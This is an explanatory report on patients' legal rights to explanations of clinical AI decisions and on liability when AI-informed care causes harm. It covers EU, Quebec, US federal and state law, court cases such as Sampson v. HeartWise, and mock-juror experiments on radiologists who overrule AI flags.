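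In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what meaningful information is. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the customer may see.

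The Court suggests a counterfactual explanation, which a layperson can use. But for a deterioration alert, this explanation would leave out the committee's choice of threshold. The patient might do better to rely on the phrase "procedure and principles actually applied", since the threshold is part of the procedure that produced her result.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which AlgoSoc reads as a reference to the GDPR. Together, the two laws still leave a large gap, which includes most diagnostic AI used as intended. The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, so it doesn't apply when a doctor really weighs a medical device's advice before deciding. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which usually doesn't include these devices.

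Even where Article 86 applies, the explanation it requires might not help someone contest a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge decisions effectively. A patient who learned that a radiologist had overruled a correct AI flag would know enough to start a challenge. A patient who learned only that triage software had ranked her as low priority would also need to know which of her symptoms the software had used.

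### Quebec's right to explanation

Quebec was the first Canadian jurisdiction to legislate a right to explanation for automated decisions in health care. Its Law 5 applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing of health information. The health body must tell the patient that the decision was automated. On request, it must also disclose the information used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision.

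Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati (2025), in *The Right to Explanation in AI*, expect the law to change physicians' duty to inform, which already requires them to tell patients what they need to know to make decisions about their care. Physicians would also have to explain an automated system's decision, even though they may not know how the system reached it. Quebec's legislators said in debate that an explanation should cover the nature of the decision and how it was made, but that definition does not bind the courts, which had not tested it when the paper was published. Noë and colleagues conclude that there is "no middle ground" and that the right to explanation is either an onerous addition to physicians' duties or an ineffective protection.

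Their case for the first possibility rests partly on the claim that nobody can fully understand systems modelled on the brain. But the law requires an explanation of the main factors behind one decision, which takes far less than a full understanding of the network. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also points to a middle ground. Without tracing every step, a hospital can test how different data would have changed a result, and it could give the physician the answer to pass on.

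The greater danger seems to be that the right will be ineffective, because Quebec's law covers only fully automated decisions and a physician usually makes the final one. The law would not help a patient in the brain-bleed case. The physician's ordinary duty to inform would still apply, and it may be the better basis for telling patients about AI, since it doesn't depend on who or what made the decision.

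### The US test of independent review

US law takes a different approach. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support software is not a medical device, which exempts it from FDA regulation. The exemption has four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional
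4. have the purpose of letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A vendor can therefore either show clinicians the basis for the software's recommendations or accept regulation of it as a device. This choice resembles the dispute between Holm's Explanation View and Validation View, except that Congress accepted either option.

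The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). For the fourth condition, the law firm Frier Levitt reports, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify:

- the intended use and the patients it is for
- the inputs it requires
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language.

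Much of this information would be the same for every patient. It helps a clinician decide whether to trust the software in general, but a nurse wondering about one patient's alert would also need to know what produced that alert.

Time pressure can cause software to fail the fourth condition, which requires that its basis can be independently reviewed. The FDA had earlier treated time-critical use as a problem under the third condition. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the new guidance moved this concern to the fourth condition but still didn't say which decisions count as time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how far the software automates the task. A written basis is no use to a nurse who has thirty seconds, so a deterioration alert would probably fail the test even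 if it came with a good explanation.

According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will also no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The study of GPT-4's advice to radiologists suggests that this change may do little harm, since radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list.

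A weakness of the fourth condition is that it concerns the software's purpose, so a vendor can meet it by designing the software to let clinicians review its advice independently, whether or not they do. In the experiments with planted errors, many clinicians who could have checked the advice followed it anyway.

Brain-bleed software fails the first condition, before this test applies, because it analyses images, which CITI Program calls a bright line. The FDA therefore regulates it as a device, however well its results are explained. Device regulation provides the agency with evidence about safety and performance but doesn't entitle the patient to an explanation.

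### Model details in certified health records

A separate rule, HTI-1, covers AI supplied with health record systems. It comes from the federal health-technology office, which certifies those systems. Since January 2025, certified systems have had to let users see details of any predictive tools the system's developer supplies. The rule lists 31 items, including the tool's intended use, its input features, how the developer checked it for fairness, and the results of any validation on outside data.

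The Epic Sepsis Model is the kind of tool the rule was meant for, because many hospitals got it with their record system. A doctor who could see that nobody had validated such a tool on outside data would have a reason to be cautious that an individual alert doesn't provide. But the duty mainly covers tools supplied by the record system's developer, so a bleed detector that the hospital buys from another company may have no entry. The duty also benefits users of the record system rather than patients, and a developer can often satisfy it by stating that an item is unavailable.

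In December 2025 the same office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements. Hospitals would then have to obtain the details through their contracts with vendors. A large hospital could probably insist on this, but a small one might have to accept what the vendor offered.

### Telling patients that AI was involved

California's Assembly Bill 3030 applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider reads and reviews it first. The law therefore requires disclosure when a chatbot sends a patient an automatic message, but not when a doctor delivers a diagnosis that AI suggested.

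Texas ties disclosure to the use of AI rather than to the message. Under Senate Bill 1188, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's medical record, must tell the patient. Since January 2026, a second law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has required providers to disclose AI use in health care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Lawyers disagree about whether this second duty extends to private hospitals, because the provision refers back to a rule for government agencies.

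The Texas duty is broader, but a hospital might meet it with a sentence on an admission form. If every patient signs a form saying "we may use AI in your diagnosis", the notice won't help any of them tell whether AI mattered in their own case. California's exemption is weak for a different reason. It removes the duty to disclose when a human has reviewed the AI's output, but a forum may need to find out whether the reviewer had time to disagree.

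### What the brain-bleed patient could learn

In the brain-bleed case, ordinary rights to see medical records help the patient more than most of the AI rules do. The table covers a situation in which the hospital stored the flag and nobody has sued yet.

| What the patient wants to know | Germany | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software take part? | Yes, on request | Yes, the practitioner must disclose it | Probably, if the patient requests the records |
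| What did it flag? | Yes, in a copy of the data | Probably, in a copy of the records | Probably, in a copy of the records |
| Who signed the report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When did someone open the scan? | Probably | Usually not | Usually not |
| How did the model compute its score? | Probably not | No | No |
| Why did the hospital choose its alert threshold? | No | No | No |

In Germany, Article 86 would not help the patient even if it covered scan-reading software, because the radiologist rejected the flag and so didn't base the decision on it. A claim under *SCHUFA* would fail for the same reason. The patient should instead ask for a copy of all their personal data under the general part of Article 15 of the GDPR, which doesn't require an automated decision. A flag on a patient's scan is data about that patient's health. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22), which concerned a German dental patient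 who suspected a mistake, the Court of Justice held that the first copy of the records is free even if the patient wants it for a lawsuit.

In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court also held that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They usually can't get the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights. Under this ruling, the patient in the brain-bleed case could learn that someone opened the scan at 02:18, three minutes after the flag.

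German civil law adds two rights. Under section 630g of the Civil Code, patients may generally inspect their complete medical file, which hospitals must keep for ten years. A software log kept outside the file could be deleted much sooner, since the AI Act's minimum retention period will be six months. Under section 630c, a doctor who can recognise circumstances that suggest a treatment error must disclose them to a patient who asks. The patient could therefore ask whether anything went wrong, and the doctor would have to mention the missed bleed to answer honestly. It is less clear whether the doctor would also have to mention the flag.

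In Texas the patient should be told that AI helped with the diagnosis, although because of the emergency this may happen after the drug is given. The notice needn't include the software's flag of a bleed or the radiologist's disagreement. To find these out, the patient can use the federal privacy law, HIPAA, which gives patients access to their medical records and to other records that a provider used, even in part, to make decisions about them. The flag seems to qualify, since the radiologist considered it before rejecting it. Logs of who opened the scan usually fall outside this right, so the patient would probably have to sue to get them.

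A California patient has the same federal right but may never think to use it. The bleed detector doesn't generate messages to patients, so Assembly Bill 3030 requires no notice, and the radiologist may write only "no bleeding" in the report. The patient would have to guess that software had analyzed the scan and then ask for its result.

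## Who is legally liable when AI-informed care causes harm

A patient who has learned about the flag may want compensation as well as an account of what happened. The three main routes to compensation each require different proof.

| Route | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinician | The clinician owed the patient a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and this caused the harm |
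| Negligence by the hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital itself was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the software, and this caused the harm |
| Defective product | The software counts as a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the harm |

### What each route involves

The standard of care is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that US law generally protects physicians who provide standard care, even if they reject AI advice that turns out to be correct. A physician who departs from standard care to follow wrong advice risks liability. The safest course for physicians is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of its value.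 The standard can also change. If most radiologists start asking for a second reading when the software disagrees with them, a radiologist who doesn't may fall below the standard.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but in many US states it also has duties of its own. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991): to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, to select competent doctors, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt adequate rules. A hospital has arguably neglected its duty to maintain equipment if it never tested a sepsis model on its own patients, and its duty to adopt adequate rules if it sends 135 alerts to two nurses. Courts have said little so far about what reasonable care of an AI system involves. Lawyers may cite the voluntary guidance that the Joint Commission, which accredits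 US hospitals, published with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025.

In a product liability claim, the patient usually argues that the design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate. Many US states require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. Cohen told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, propose such a design, or prove that the AI caused the outcome. A computational explanation could help with all three.

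US courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. A deterioration score could be treated either way, because it is information produced by design choices.

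FDA clearance is usually not a complete defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many claims about devices that passed the agency's most demanding review. But most AI devices, including brain-bleed detectors, went through a less demanding review that compares a new device with one already on sale, and the Court allowed ordinary claims about such devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

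A contract claim like the one in the nH Predict case avoids most of these difficulties, but few patients have a written promise about who will make the decisions.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, Isaac Health, used a screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a company in Texas. FindLaw's *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* reproduces the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion, which describes how the programme worked:

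1. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise.
2. HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software.
3. The software compared the results with set protocols and produced a report that marked each one normal or abnormal.
4. The report went back to the clinic without any review by a doctor at HeartWise.

Sampson's report put the ultrasound measurements of his heart in the normal range. A nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health, according to his mother. He died 17 days later from an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

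His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled against her on every claim without a trial. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in May 2023.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | She had neither alleged nor shown a failure in the company's own tasks |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Sent back | There was enough evidence that her husband had relied on the company's website |
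| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Sent back | They had never asked the trial court to rule on this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He was already there for his appointment when he saw its advertising |

The court did not decide whether the doctors were careless or whether the advertising was false.

The court used the licence of the developer, HeartWise, to work out which tasks belonged to whom. The licence said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply accurate protocols, while the doctors had to interpret scans, diagnose and refer. The complaint accused HeartWise of failing at the doctors' tasks. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives only part of this reasoning when it says that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final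 medical decisions to doctors. The fraud claim against HeartWise also survived.

Alicia Sampson's own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise. He said that its programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. Her lawyers argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but the complaint hadn't alleged this and neither expert supported it.

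The court agreed that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. Another claimant might therefore succeed against a vendor with an identical licence by showing that the vendor's protocols were wrong. An account of how the software classified the measurements would be central to that claim. It would have added little in Alicia Sampson's case, because the dispute was about who should have looked further.

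A footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reports one doctor's testimony that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. An ultrasonographer took the measurements, HeartWise entered them, and Sampson received a "normal" result although no physician had examined the images. The licence gave the doctors the final say, but there is little sign that they used it here. This testimony about who did what helps HeartWise and hurts the doctors.

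### Skounakis v. Sotillo

The New Jersey case of *Skounakis v. Sotillo* raised the question of who is qualified to criticise a program's recommendation. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) explains that Dr Sotillo prescribed phendimetrazine and liothyronine to Mrs Skounakis, who wanted to lose weight. She died of a blocked coronary artery. Her husband sued the doctor and Dr. G's Franchising Companies, whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination.

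His expert, a cardiologist, said the program fell below the standard of care because the drugs' harmful combined effects were well known. The trial judge excluded this opinion because the cardiologist was not a software expert, and ruled for both defendants. In March 2018 the appeals court reversed. It held that the expert's opinion did not need to address the details of the software, since the question was whether the drugs were appropriate for this patient.

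The ruling strongly supports the view that a court can judge a recommendation without knowing how a computer produced it. But it decided whether the cardiologist could testify, not whether the company was liable, and it concerned a recommendation that a specialist could assess on its face. By contrast, if a deterioration model gives a patient a 30% risk and she deteriorates, no expert can call the score wrong from that one case. The expert would need to know what happened to many patients with similar scores.

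Weiss also raises a question the court did not address, which is how accurate the law should require a decision support program to be. A practising physician can say what a careful doctor would prescribe, but it is less clear that they can say how often a reasonably good program may be wrong.

### The learned intermediary rule

Even if the software counts as a product, the vendor may argue that it warned the doctor. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. Almost all US states apply the rule to drugs, and courts commonly extend it to devices that only a clinician can order or use.

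In *Skounakis*, the official information for liothyronine already warned against using it for weight loss. Weiss asks whether Dr. G's could have relied on that warning if its program had told the doctor to read the label. The appeal didn't settle this. The better answer is probably no, because the rule concerns failures to warn, and recommending a dangerous combination is worse than leaving out a warning.

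The rule also fits AI systems awkwardly because it assumes that the physician received the warning and could act on it. A vendor may put its false-alarm rate in a manual that only the hospital's purchasing committee reads. Even a radiologist who has seen the figure may have no time to act on it during a night shift. Whether the warning reached the person making the decision depends on how the hospital used the system, and the hospital's training records may be enough to establish this.

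New Jersey recognises an exception. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), its Supreme Court held that a company that advertises a drug directly to patients can't rely on physicians alone to pass on the warnings. The surviving fraud claim in *Sampson* has a different legal basis but also involves promotion to patients, since HeartWise had promoted its programme to them on its website.

### How the EU shifts the burden of proof

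The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also addresses the difficulty of proving a defect in something the claimant can't examine. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

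- **Disclosure.** If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require a comprehensible presentation.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
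- **Presumed cause.** If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Complexity.** The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely.

The complexity rule matters most for AI. According to the directive's preamble, claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics, or how those characteristics make causation harder to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions, and it has the model, the training data and the engineers. The manufacturer may therefore need an explanation of the computation for its defence, rather than the patient having to obtain one before suing.

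This seems a sensible way to deal with opacity, because it puts the burden of explaining the model on the party best able to explain it. But the directive doesn't define "likely", so courts in different countries may require different amounts of evidence, and a patient may still need an expert to provide enough.

The safety-rule presumption also depends on other legislation. A vendor that gives hospitals inadequate instructions for a high-risk device may eventually breach the AI Act, but the relevant duties don't apply to medical devices yet, so for now claimants will have to rely mainly on existing device law.

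Software that was on the market before the cut-off stays under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. But if an update or continued learning substantially modifies a system, the modified version counts as newly marketed. A bleed detector sold in 2024 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

A clause like the one in HeartWise's licence would protect a vendor much less in Europe. The directive forbids contract terms that exclude or limit liability to the injured person, and a doctor's mistake that contributed to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

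The directive generally does not cover a hospital unless it built the software for its own use or substantially modified someone else's. National negligence law still governs claims against clinicians and hospitals. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

Section 630h of the German Civil Code already gives patients some help. If a doctor fails to record a medically essential step, the court presumes that the doctor didn't take it. If re-examining an area flagged by the AI counted as such a step, a radiologist who didn't mention the re-examination in the report would have to prove that it happened. Patients can rely on this presumption without an explanation of the model.

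### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants US law to move liability away from physicians. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework on who should answer for "decisions, actions and failures" involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. Because physicians don't control much of how AI is built and introduced, the AMA thinks it unfair to rely on them as the safeguard for patients (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

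Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's legal losses. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify its vendor, the hospital may end up paying when a patient wins a case against the vendor. Cohen told Medical Brief that these agreements can complicate a lawsuit, because the defendants may also blame one another.

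Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a specific product. An earlier AMA policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, would assign "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI.

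The proposal is most persuasive when a physician can't check the advice. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the physician can't see what information the system received, blaming the physician would make them a moral crumple zone. A UK team led by the intensive care doctor Tom Lawton similarly warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI.

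The case for protecting a radiologist who can examine the scan is much weaker. Protection would also depend heavily on the words "as intended". Vendors typically intend brain-bleed software to assist a radiologist who reads every scan, so one who signed reports without opening the images would not qualify. A court would need the viewing log to find out whether the radiologist had opened them.

Protection for physicians could also leave patients with nobody to sue. A vendor could argue, as HeartWise did, that the doctor made the decision, while the doctor could rely on the new statute. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help, since an insurer pays only if the vendor is liable. Lawmakers who adopt the AMA's protection would therefore have to create a corresponding duty for vendors or hospitals. The October framework assigns them responsibilities, but it doesn't bind courts.

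The AMA has also called for AI tools that give explanations physicians can interpret and act on, which may increase what the law expects of its members. A physician who has such an explanation will find it harder to argue that an error was impossible to notice. A speaker at an AMA event, quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and asked for mandatory transparency from developers.

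### Hospitals, developers and patients' advocates

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform. According to Bettelheim, they argue that the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. Vendors know the model better, but they may not know what happened to the patients. In Bern, researchers noticed the intensive care model's odd response to old lactate tests only after linking its scores to later organ failure. That kind of monitoring requires both the hospital's data and the vendor's knowledge.

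AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This regulatory position also affects liability, because a patient may later need the monitoring data to prove a defect.

HeartWise's brief shows more clearly how a developer defends itself in court. The company compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. The comparison is too favorable to the software, because an X-ray doesn't come labeled "normal." The experiments on automation bias suggest that such a label can change what a clinician concludes.

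While EU lawmakers were debating the new liability rules, the consumer group BEUC argued for reversing the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show that their AI had not caused the harm. The final directive does not go that far, because the claimant must first show that a defect or a causal link is likely. BEUC's proposal would help patients who have good claims but cannot get the evidence, but it would also make manufacturers defend weak claims.

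### The brain-bleed case in court

The patient's best claim is against the radiologist. The duty of care is clear, and another radiologist can look at the scan and say whether a careful reader would have seen the blood. As in *Skounakis*, this expert doesn't have to understand the software. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the correct flag can count against the radiologist. The flag also raises the question of whether a careful radiologist would have looked again or called a colleague.

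Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness, and it doesn't depend on how the model computed its score. The patient was already bleeding and might have suffered brain damage without the drug. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with this kind of bleed would be severely disabled without t-PA, and 70 of 100 with it. The drug then accounts for 30 of the 70 disabled patients, or 43%. Most US states require proof that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone the patient would lose. To pass 50%, the drug would have to more than double the risk. The patient's own scans could still establish causation, for example by showing a small bleed before the drug and a massive one afterwards. Some states also compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome.

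A claim about the hospital's own conduct would focus on its rules. In the earlier example, radiologists were wrong about one in 58 of the flags they overruled. If the hospital knew this, the patient could argue that it should have required a second reader before anyone gave t-PA. The hospital could reply that stroke patients lose brain tissue while they wait for a second reading. A court would want to know whether the stroke committee had ever weighed these risks. The patient would also have to show that a second reader would probably have seen the bleed.

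The product claim is the weakest, because the software was right. The patient could argue that a detector with so many false alarms teaches radiologists to ignore it, and that a better design would have separated strong alerts from doubtful ones. The vendor would answer that it had disclosed the false-alarm rate and that the radiologist could check the scan. The learned intermediary rule might support that answer, but only against a claim of failure to warn.

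The legal position changes if the software misses the bleed and the radiologist agrees with it. One miss doesn't prove a defect, since no detector finds every bleed. But an explanation might show that the model ignored part of the image because of a scanner artefact, and that a simple correction would have fixed the problem. In the EU, the patient could ask for the vendor's test results and earlier complaints about similar scans. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, which arguably includes a bleed detector, failed to do so.

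| Question in court | A computational explanation as evidence | A record of the system's role as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the radiologist careless? | A heat map, if it was on the screen at the time | When the radiologist opened the scan, and the reason for accepting or overruling the result |
| Was the hospital careless? | A fault with its scanners that it knew about and ignored | The committee's minutes, audits of overruled flags and rules on second readers |
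| Was the software defective? | Why it missed the bleed, and whether another design would have caught it | Which version ran, and with what settings |
| Did a missed bleed by the software cause the harm? | Usually little | Whether the radiologist saw the software's result before reaching a conclusion |

A product claim can fail even if an explanation of the model's output proves a defect, because the patient must also show that the defect caused the harm. Suppose the radiologist missed a bleed on the scan, wrote "no bleeding" and only then opened the software's result, which had missed it too. The vendor could argue that the patient would have received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA anyway. The patient could answer that a correct flag would have prompted a second look, but would have to persuade the court that this radiologist would have changed the report.

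## How jurors and medical experts assign blame

In a US trial, jurors would normally decide whether the radiologist in the brain-bleed case had been careless. Few real verdicts on medical AI are available to study because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have instead given people short descriptions of a lawsuit, changed a fact or two between versions, and compared the answers.

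### A correct flag and two error rates

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

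| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI flag raised the share siding with the patient by 16.6 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share did not differ significantly from the share without AI.

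Fewer participants sided with the patient when they were told the AI's error rate. In the brain-bleed case, giving a false omission rate of 1% lowered the share siding with the patient by 16 percentage points, and giving a false discovery rate of 50% lowered it by 24. In the cancer case, the reductions were about 7 and 6 points. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity.

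In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the 50% figure well but fits the 1% figure less well, which makes the software sound very reliable. Participants given the 1% figure may have reasoned that if such a reliable program also missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

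That reasoning would be risky, because a 1% false omission rate doesn't measure what share of bleeds the software misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 20 scans and is right about 10 of them, so its false discovery rate is 50%. It misses the other 10 bleeds among the 980 scans it leaves unflagged, so its false omission rate is about 1%. Software with the error rates in the experiment could therefore miss half of all bleeds. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, software with nearly the same two rates could catch 91 of the 100 bleeds.

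The 50% figure could also count against the radiologist. If half of all flags are right, then judging by the flag alone, a flagged patient has an even chance of having a bleed, which is a good reason to be careful with t-PA. A juror would learn more from the share of overruled flags that turned out to be real bleeds, which was one in 58 in the earlier example. None of the five versions included that share.

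### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The brain-bleed case comes from the same group's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the software and then again with it.

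Among participants told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two readings. The difference is 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Participants were 41% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, which Penn State rounds up to "almost 50%".

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the result for two readings was close to the earlier result without AI. Reading the image before seeing the AI's output seems to have removed most of the penalty for overruling a correct flag. A viewing log, unlike a heat map, could prove that this first reading took place. In the example record, the radiologist saw the flag first, so jurors would probably treat the case as a single reading.

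The experiment doesn't show whether jurors were lenient because the first reading was independent or because there were two readings. A third version, with both readings after the flag, would have distinguished these explanations. It's also unclear whether a radiologist who reads the scan twice deserves the leniency, since they had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times.

Reading every scan twice also takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each radiology practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

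An older study suggests that the early reading would need to be on record. The review *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* describes a simulation by Barry and colleagues about a patient who did not have a prostate cancer test. Of the mock jurors who heard that the physician's notes didn't mention discussing the test's risks and benefits, 83% found negligence. One explained that if something wasn't documented, it wasn't done.

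### Following or rejecting treatment advice

The radiology experiments concern a wrong diagnosis. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) is about a treatment decision, where a doctor can depart from the AI's advice, from standard care, or from both. In its scenario, a woman has ovarian cancer, and a program called Oncology-AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). Her doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in all four versions.

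The researchers analysed answers from 1,356 US adults, who rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US jurors must choose between experts hired by each side.

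| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' third figure as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

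In the 2020 sample, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. The pattern held in the 2023 US sample, which Tacconelli and colleagues call a replication, but the two effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. The effect of the AI's agreement was only about a third as large as in 2020. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

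In every sample, participants rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it, but the doctor who rejected it departed from both the AI and standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's advice from that of the dose. Both US samples and the German adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose as less reasonable if the AI had recommended a different one. The German physicians' ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. However, these physicians rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose as significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it.

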